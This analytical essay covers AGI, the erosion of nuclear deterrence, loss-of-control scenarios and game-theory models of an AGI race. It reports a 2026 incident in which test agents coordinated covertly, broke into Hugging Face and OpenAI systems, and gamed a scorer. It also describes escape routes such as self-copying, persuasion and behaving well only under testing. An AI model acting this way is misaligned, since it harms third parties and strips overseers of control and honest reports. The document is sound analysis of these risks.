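# Loss of Control and the Breakdown of Deterrence in Strategic Thinking about AGI

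## Deterrence, AGI and the argument that joins them

For most of the nuclear age, fear of retaliation has helped keep nuclear-armed states from attacking one another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, could weaken this deterrence in two ways. A state that built AGI first might learn to disarm or overpower its rivals. Its developers might also lose control of it, and the threat of a strike on cities, which restrains governments, may not deter a machine. Strategic analysts increasingly treat these dangers as a single problem and describe it mostly in Cold War terms.

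### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring them too much harm in return. In deterrence by denial, a state makes an attack likely to fail by hiding its missiles, hardening its bases or building defences. In deterrence by punishment, it threatens to retaliate even if the attack succeeds. Punishment works only if the victim knows whom to punish, a difficulty that Karl Mueller discusses in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. It would be clear who was responsible for a missile strike on an AI facility, but it might not be clear who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination.

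Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment, so it requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Accurate missiles long ago made fixed silos vulnerable, so the United States, Russia and China put warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, as Geist and Lohn (2018) recount in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* When two rivals both have such forces, each can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. This is mutual assured destruction (MAD), which Geist and Lohn call "a condition, rather than a strategy". Both superpowers hoped to escape it. Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a missile shield, and the Soviet Union developed an elaborate civil defence programme.

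North Korea shows how much security a second-strike capability can give a weak state. Its population is 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 such a state would have needed a great power to protect it. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were new less because of their explosive power than because that power lets a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares war before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win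 if it cares more about what is at stake.

MAD protects a homeland better than it protects an ally. If an American president could answer a Soviet invasion of western Europe only by starting a war that would destroy the United States, Moscow might doubt that he would answer. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, said that American retaliation needed to be only five per cent credible to deter the Russians, but ninety-five per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. Because such promises are open to doubt, Geist and Lohn argue that AI could do harm without coming close to ending MAD, by making retaliation less certain at some level of conflict.

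Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. Crisis stability concerns decisions made over days or hours. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, leaders could not easily back down without looking weak, and manoeuvring nuclear forces to signal resolve raised the chance of a war that nobody had decided to start. Arms races develop over years, as each state responds to what the other builds. If one state builds a missile shield, its rival may fear for its own ability to retaliate and build weapons to get around the shield, even if the shield does not work. Geist and Lohn trace Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone to this kind of anxiety about American missile defence and targeting. Measures that strengthen one kind of stability can weaken another. The threat of huge automatic retaliation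 is a good deterrent against a surprise attack (which Geist and Lohn treat separately, as "first-strike stability"), but it is very dangerous in a crisis, when a false step could set it off.

### What the authors mean by AGI

Each contributor to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection defines AGI separately. The editors found that most of the definitions describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, with some autonomy. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, leaves autonomy out of its general definition and requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Fearon uses the term for everything from current machine learning to superintelligence, because people have made revolutionary claims for all of it. Under a less demanding definition, AGI arrives sooner but looks less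 able to overturn the balance of power, since a program could match a competent office worker without being able to find submarines.

Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in similar words. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, requires superiority in every cognitive field. Mazarr uses a looser definition in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where AI must perform thousands of functions as well as humans do, and in some cases dramatically better, which other authors might call AGI. Fearon thinks "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is a placeholder rather than a real definition, and he prefers to ask what such a machine still could not do.

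A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others, whatever they do. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare it to the Conquistadors' position against the Aztecs. The usual route to such a lead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a rapid, self-reinforcing sequence. But a state that owns AGI would not automatically have this advantage. CNAS points out that the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, at a cost that compares well with other means, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable.

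Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some authors mean a dramatic event. Jim Mitre of RAND, for example, told a US Senate subcommittee that an AGI could "break out of the box" and become an independent actor in world affairs (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues also include a gradual erosion of control. CNAS groups loss of control with large-scale misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. For Rehman, loss of control is where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails, because even the doomsday device feared during the Cold War was a crude object, and keeping it safe meant controlling people.

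### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dominance. Under subnuclear dominance, one state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence still holds. Their examples of technologies that could allow this include a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and a new generation of drones. Under a strategic monopoly, nuclear deterrence fails as well, and the winner decides every rival's fate. That would take something like sensors that reveal submarines in the open ocean, a means of finding every mobile launcher, or a defence that stops retaliatory missiles.

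Much depends on which of the two AGI could deliver. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that if nuclear deterrence survives, states will keep restraining themselves for fear of reprisal, and there will be real limits on what one nuclear power can impose on another, even with a large AI lead. If deterrence erodes, one state could have an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others. Fearon is more optimistic. He doubts that AGI would bring a strategic monopoly, and he expects lesser forms of superiority to give little leverage over a nuclear state's vital interests, because that state can still enter the auction. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large lead could let one power disarm another.

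The boundary is also less clear than it sounds, because an instrument of subnuclear dominance can start a nuclear war. Geist and Lohn observed in 2018 that AI might help conventional munitions destroy hardened missile silos. A government could threaten to use these munitions far more plausibly than nuclear weapons, but they would target the other side's nuclear deterrent. That country might then launch its missiles for fear of losing them.

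### The argument in five steps

Hendrycks and colleagues state nearly all of the combined argument, and *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a condensed version. The version below adds points from other authors.

1. AGI may arrive suddenly, and rivals may not notice. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Rehman expects no equivalent for the first superintelligence. This step is a claim about technology and stands alone.

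2. Its owner might dominate. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". This step leans on step 1, because a lead that builds slowly and in plain view gives others time to respond. Rehman cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through economies. Slow arrival weakens step 2 without refuting it.

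3. Rivals therefore race to catch up, or attack while they still can. This step requires leaders to believe step 2. It does not require step 2 to be true. The owner of AGI might attack as well: Goldstein and Salib, in a 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, suggest that it could be tempted to conquer its rivals before they acquire AGI of their own.

4. Racing weakens safety. Developers who fear coming second spend less time on testing and security. This step needs a race, but not necessarily one between states. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, sees companies cutting corners already, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two barely controlled races, one among a handful of firms and one between two superpowers.

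5. Either a dominant state or an uncontrolled AI escapes the threat of retaliation. The dominant state needs step 2 in its strongest form, a strategic monopoly. The uncontrolled AI needs neither step 2 nor step 3. A single careful developer with no competitors could still lose control of a system, and step 4 only makes that likelier.

This is closer to several arguments that share parts than to a simple chain, so refuting one step does not necessarily refute the rest. Fearon makes a strong case against step 2 and the dominant-state half of step 5, but he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency. His scepticism could be entirely correct without weakening the argument about uncontrolled AI. Nor would it refute step 3, because a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may still attack. Mueller accordingly makes leaders'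 perceptions central to stability.

Sarah Kreps criticizes the argument on different grounds. She places the main danger in a long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend, and she suggests that a faster and more transparent race could stabilize relations by giving everyone the same expectations. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. They disagree partly about whether states under competitive pressure would ever be transparent, as Kreps's proposal requires.

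No state has yet gained dominance through AGI or attacked a rival for approaching it, so steps 2 and 3 rest on historical analogy, theory and simulation. Some commercial behaviour supports step 4. The two halves of the argument are linked mostly by their effect on each other. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, name two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: arrangements under which humans keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among competing powers to make those arrangements possible.

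### How two literatures met

In May and June 2017 RAND held three workshops, of 16, 19 and 15 people, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers considered how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. Geist and Lohn's 2018 paper, which came out of those workshops, is mostly about what people now call narrow AI, such as software that analyses sensor data, recognises targets or advises leaders in a crisis. They set superintelligence aside because they thought it would either save or destroy humanity and make nuclear strategy trivial in both cases. They focused instead on systems that remain fallible and inferior to humans in at least some respects. The paper divides the experts into three groups. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would make AI destabilising were too hard for it, "Alarmists" expected AI to upset the nuclear balance, and "Subversionists" stressed how easily an enemy could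 trick it. Perhaps the paper's most durable point is that a system for tracking missile launchers can be destabilising even if it only appears capable.

The literature on superintelligence began with the machine itself and whether anyone could control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a self-improving AI might surpass human intelligence within hours or minutes, and would then either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity. Geist and Lohn reported in 2018 that most AI experts regarded superintelligence as neither imminent nor inevitable.

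Strategists began to take up the possibility as AI improved. RAND started a research initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would confer a military advantage comparable perhaps only with that of nuclear weapons. The two literatures properly came together in March 2025, when Mitre gave his Senate testimony and Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, published that September, international relations scholars such as Fearon tested the claims against older deterrence theory.

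Much of the work published in 2026 concerns what governments should do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China, as early nuclear strategists did for the arms race of their time. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning. Zweibelson (2026), however, contends in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI at all. Geist's work shows some of the change in the field. He set superintelligence aside in 2018, but in 2025 he co-wrote a RAND paper on what even superintelligent computers could not do.

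Many of these authors avoid saying how close existing systems are to AGI. On 27 August 2026, CNAS described AI as progressing steadily and noted forecasts of AGI in the near to medium term, but offered no judgement of its own. It assumed a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and called what followed informed speculation. Brundage, by contrast, forecast in September 2025 that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, acknowledge that nobody may ever be able to say exactly when AGI was reached.

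## How AGI could slip out of human control

An uncontrolled AI would probably come from ordinary training. Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data and then reward results they like, which makes the rewarded behaviour more common (a method called reinforcement learning). They do not write goals into the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a system trained this way could end up working against its developers. The early steps of that account can be checked against an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's own systems broke into another company's servers during a test.

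### From reward to power-seeking

A reward only approximates what developers want, and a system can earn it in ways they never intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the well-known example of a program for a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, and more capable systems do it in more elaborate ways. One OpenAI agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs) was asked to recreate a software package. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied that into its answer and earned a high reward. Its written reasoning shows that it considered whether this was allowed before going ahead. Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent reward hacking, because a system might understand what its designers wanted and still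 pursue what they had rewarded.

Even when the reward is accurate, developers know little about a system's motives. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A programming agent that passes every test may have learned to aim for working software or only for passing tests. Its developers might not find out which until they use it where the two goals call for different behaviour.

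Rendall and colleagues argue that this kind of misalignment can be dangerous, rather than just a nuisance, because power, resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI trying to maximise a factory's output will fall short if someone switches it off. The AI need not be hostile, or even conscious, to be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric project despite having nothing against ants.

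This argument about incentives does not establish how strongly a real system would respond to them. If a system's goals concerned only its immediate task, seizing power might be more trouble than it was worth. Some more optimistic writers suggest that a superintelligence would arrive at the values humans would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that a machine could have the insight without acting on it. They do not claim to know how likely misaligned power-seeking is, and they cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that it poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

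Testing may not catch a misaligned system before release, because current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. A system with goals of its own would have a reason to behave well until nobody could correct it. Rendall and colleagues cite several studies of deception in existing models, though they note that experts disagree about whether developers would detect a misaligned system in time. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, but bad behaviour is still strong evidence of misalignment, particularly when the system knows it is in a test, as OpenAI's agents did.

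### How quickly control could go

Developers correct faults between one version of a system and the next, and an intelligence explosion could sharply shorten the time they have to do so.

Whether the interval between generations of AI shrinks depends on how much each generation speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to build. Suppose each generation doubles the pace of research. If the next one takes one and a half times as much work as the last, a first interval of 12 months shortens to 9 months and then to just under 7. If it takes three times as much work, the intervals lengthen to 18 months and then 27, even though AI is doing valuable research throughout. So evidence that AI helps with AI research is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion is happening.

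Rendall and colleagues think that the early stages of a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement may already be visible in how much AI engineering depends on coding agents. That dependence is some evidence of how much AI helps, but it reveals little about how fast the work is getting harder. They also note that better AI attracts more investment and more chips. Faster progress could therefore come from the extra money. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating even if budgets, staff and the supply of chips stopped growing, but it is hard to tell whether that would happen while investment is rising so quickly.

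William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. Rendall and colleagues cite David Thorstad and Tom Reed for perhaps the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Other sceptics, including Fearon, point out that a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production before it changes much. This is a good objection to the claim that a lead in AI would quickly become military dominance. It gives less reason to expect that humans would keep control of AI, because better software can take effect inside a data centre without a new factory, although researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

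Scenarios of sudden loss of control usually involve a fast intelligence explosion, in which a system copies itself elsewhere or disables its overseers before they understand what is happening. Humans could also lose control gradually. A government might hand over one decision after another because AI was faster or cheaper, until nobody on its staff understood the work well enough to check it. This could happen even with an obedient system that never deceived anyone or tried to escape. The government could still switch the system off, but it might no longer be able to manage without it.

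Surveys do not settle how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point, and 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. These opinions predate the systems of 2026, and many people now expect AGI much sooner. The estimates for power-seeking AI also do not measure the chance of losing control, because an AI that seeks power may fail to get it.

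### A third danger in the arms race

In an AI race between the United States and China, as in earlier arms races, one side could lose or the two could go to war. Rendall and colleagues add the danger of losing control of the AI, which would threaten the winner as much as the loser. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy that it led, but a superintelligence that escaped control might lead the hierarchy instead. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise treat one state's loss of control as a danger to every other state.

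The remedies for these dangers conflict, because a government that fears defeat has a reason to hurry, and hurrying leaves less time to make a system safe. A rival can win only if it keeps control of its own AI, so an American official who thinks control is very hard to keep should worry less about China winning and more about China losing control of its AI.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments yet take superintelligence seriously enough to start a war over it. They add that leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are unlikely to attack a rival's data centres but also unlikely to guard against an AI that escapes. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want Washington to avoid provoking it into doing so.

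They also criticise Fearon for asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the threat is probable. The criticism is also a little unfair to Fearon, who took no position on uncontrolled AI.

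Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that humans could simply switch off a dangerous superintelligence, because shutdown would frustrate almost any aim it had. It would also be far more capable than the people trying to control it. They suggest that it might spread copies of itself through the internet as computer viruses do, persuade people to leave it running, or gain bargaining power by breaking into critical systems. They also quote Lukas Gloor's idea that it could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise of world domination.

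Some of these routes are harder than they sound. A computer virus is small and runs on ordinary computers, but the most capable AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips. An escaped copy would need access to those chips and a host who did not notice or did not mind. In Gloor's version, the AI finds a willing host. Persuasion looks more plausible than it once did, since Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans.

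The comparison with children, however, is largely circular, because it starts with a machine already far cleverer than the people controlling it, and such a machine could escape their control almost by definition. Rendall and colleagues accept that humans might stop a system before it reached that level, although a system that expected this might act first. Much then depends on whether people would notice the problem in time and choose to act, and there is now some evidence about that.

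### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and many of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in shared internal software. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

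Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

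The agents' aim was narrow. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as interested in how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but believed the scoring system would also check whether they had obtained them honestly. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

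The agents knew that they were breaking the rules. In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, though it carried on with the intrusion, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. The transcripts contradict a late July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI had not known it was hacking. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the AI "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts give him some support, since most of the agents were looking for information.

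Such misgivings rarely made much difference to what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR found three to six agents that considered reporting the misconduct to a human, but none that tried to do so.

OpenAI traces some of this to training. Agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and the training reinforced the habit. This fits the first step of Rendall and colleagues' account well. The fit with power-seeking is looser. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and information for the group.

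The agents' behavior does not fit well with self-preservation. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others cheat. This suggests that a capable system pursuing a goal will not always try to keep itself running, though it does not refute the theory, which treats survival as valuable only when it serves a goal.

The agents also used deception, mainly against software. At least 96 transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, all as small, obvious tests of a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people.

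One weakness of these findings is that METR relied on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR says that it had to defer substantially to the analysis agents, that they made errors, and that it could not rule out that they had lied. This was a small-scale example of the gradual kind of dependence, since the investigators had no practical way to study misbehaving AI in the time available without trusting more AI. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

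The case does not seem unique. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have used improvised message boards. Rendall and colleagues cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, as further evidence that systems knowingly break rules to get reward.

### Noticing in time

OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it decided to, so the incident does not support the claim that switching a system off would fail. But the decision took a long time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff traced the activity to the test, but according to OpenAI, those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents crashed the shared software by overloading it. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July,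 before the leaders handling the problem understood that agents were communicating with one another.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July and ended when Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out. Three days later the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI stopped the test runs and later encrypted the main model and locked its own researchers out of it.

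For much of this time the agents acted without human direction, but OpenAI could still shut them down. This was a serious failure of oversight, not a lasting loss of control. It was also far from a takeover, since the agents were trying to pass a test and often got in one another's way. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". METR thinks it likely that the safeguards OpenAI had not used would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

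None of that shows how a more capable system would behave, or even how these agents would have behaved with more at stake. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents to answer such questions. METR had no access to the main model.

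## Why competing states might deploy AGI before it is safe

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July 2026 once it decided to. A government that thought a rival was about to deploy AGI might decide not to stop its own system, even if it knew the system could escape control. Several authors use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a government would make that decision. They disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster would deter competing states, mostly because they assume different things about what a rival would do if a state waited.

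### When restraint can last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by taking resources away from safety. One country is certain to get AGI first and receives A, while the other can still adopt the technology and receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, c, from misalignment, misuse and conflict between great powers.

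Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter. The expected payoffs are then as follows, with Country 1's first in each pair.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to baseline | 60, 60 | 40 − c, 80 − c |
| Country 1 accelerates | 80 − c, 40 − c | 60 − c, 60 − c |

If Country 2 keeps to the baseline, Country 1 gains 20 by accelerating but loses c. When c is 10, accelerating leaves it 10 better off. Country 2 reasons in the same way, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. When c is 30, a country that accelerated alone would get 50 instead of 60, so neither has a reason to do it. In general, restraint can be stable if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). This threshold is lower than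 the full advantage of being first, because accelerating only improves the odds of winning.

Mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large c is. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 60 − c by accelerating and 40 − c by holding back, so it loses c either way. A greater danger therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, and each government still has to convince the other that it will hold back.

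This result assumes that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. If a second accelerated project made disaster likelier, a country could reduce the danger by holding back even while its rival raced. In the example, it would hold back if its own project added more than 20 to the expected loss. Abraham and colleagues list this among several changes that could alter their results. They also assume that both governments agree about the risks and benefits, which is optimistic for Washington and Beijing.

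In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any of many rounds, and both countries profit from ordinary AI progress until it does. These profits matter more if AGI is likely to take a long time. A long wait therefore makes restraint easier if a country earns more by being cautious, and harder if it earns more by accelerating. In the second case, each country can encourage restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. This threat can work if mutual caution is more profitable than mutual acceleration, but only if each side can tell when the other is cheating.

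### How a shared disaster can drop out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he revised in May 2026, starts with a race already under way. The first player to deploy AGI is the leader, and the other is the follower. V is the value of the prize, p is the chance that the AGI is safe, and D is the loss each player suffers if it is not. The leader has also invested I, and the follower receives a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

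- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

Both payoffs include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, so it cancels when we subtract the follower's payoff from the leader's, leaving (1 − 2S)pV − I. If the follower's share, S, is below one half, leading is therefore better than following when V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)p). This threshold for pre-emption does not depend on the size of the disaster.

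D does affect whether leading is worthwhile in itself, because the leader's expected payoff is positive only when V is greater than (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p). Suppose I is 1, S is 0 and p is 0.5. The threshold for pre-emption is 2 whatever D is, but the threshold for a positive payoff is 12 if D is 10 and 102 if D is 100.

If the prize is worth 5 and D is 10, the leader's expected loss is 3.5 and the follower's is 5. A player who must either lead or follow will choose to lead, although neither player would lose anything if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

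Subtracting the first threshold from the second gives 10 when D is 10 and 100 when D is 100, so the region widens as the potential disaster grows. Tan reaches the same conclusion, but Proposition 3 in his draft subtracts the thresholds in the reverse order and gets the sign wrong. Proposition 2 also mistakenly makes the region's existence depend on V. Comparing the two thresholds gives the condition D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)), which does not contain V. If the follower gets nothing, any D above zero satisfies this condition.

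A wider region means that deployment has a negative expected payoff over a wider range of prizes. States do not become more eager to deploy as the danger grows, because the threshold for pre-emption stays at 2. A planner who cared about both players would count the disaster twice and wait for a prize of 22 when D is 10, or 202 when D is 100.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives with a payoff of zero. Here p is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and the state should attack only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p, which is again 12 or 102 with the same numbers. The worse a nuclear war would be, the less tempting a first strike becomes. In Tan's AGI race, waiting does not protect a state from disaster, because its rival's mistakes can still cause one.

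If a player thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, the size of the disaster matters again, but now a larger disaster encourages deployment. Suppose the player gives its own AGI a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 40 per cent chance. Deploying first then seems to make disaster ten percentage points less likely. Tan multiplies this difference by D and calls the result the "saviour premium". If D is 10, the threshold for pre-emption falls from 2 to zero, and the player would deploy even with no prize.

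Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has argued that his firm needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Two rivals may each believe they are the safer one, but at most one can be right. If one is safer and somebody is certain to deploy, everyone is better off if the safer one deploys first. By the same formula, a player that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have reason to let the rival lead.

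Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race, because it would mainly raise estimates of D. But an accident could also make people think AGI was less likely to be safe. If their estimate of p fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold for pre-emption would rise from 2 to 10, so an accident could delay deployment even in Tan's model.

### If the rival might wait too

Tan compares leading only with following, which assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If the other player also waits, the payoff from waiting is zero, as in the nuclear standoff, and the shared loss again deters deployment.

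Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. We can extend Tan's payoffs by supposing that the rival might also wait, in which case nobody deploys. With D at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the prize needed to justify deploying first is:

| Chance that the rival deploys if one waits | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 12 |
| 50 per cent | 52 |
| 0 per cent | 102 |

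Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will also hold back makes the prize needed to justify deployment six times as large. The shared loss becomes irrelevant to the decision only when the rival is certain to deploy.

Delay can also be valuable even if the rival is sure to deploy eventually. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research, but he compares leading now with following a rival who also deploys now. Suppose the rival would take another year, and its AGI would then have a 60 per cent chance of being safe instead of 50. With D at 100, the player who waits expects to lose 40, and deploying first is worthwhile only for a prize above 22.

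The follower may also do better than Tan expects. He sets its share of the prize close to zero because he thinks the first state to get AGI will dominate the other completely. If the follower could still obtain 40 per cent, the threshold for pre-emption would be 10, not 2. Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another, and this is also a reason to doubt the pressure to race.

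Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race has started, while he describes a race already in progress. Their models are more alike than this suggests. In both, the prospect of a loss that both sides would suffer cannot deter a player who is sure that its rival will go ahead. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, it can deter a player who expects its rival to hold back. The practical question is whether a government can still change what its rival will do.

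In Root's basic model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The prospect of AGI producing "wonder weapons", the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and repeated play all make matters worse. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repetition because it lets countries punish cheating. Root also finds that risks of misuse, misalignment or proliferation that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation. Tan's cancellation might not apply to these risks if one country's restraint reduced the total risk even while the other carried on.

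### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) fairly describes the case for racing, which it opposes. Supporters of racing think AGI will soon be feasible and will give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. They also think that national security will depend on who gets this advantage, and that a rival is racing or probably will. If all this is true, a country that holds back leaves itself vulnerable to its rival.

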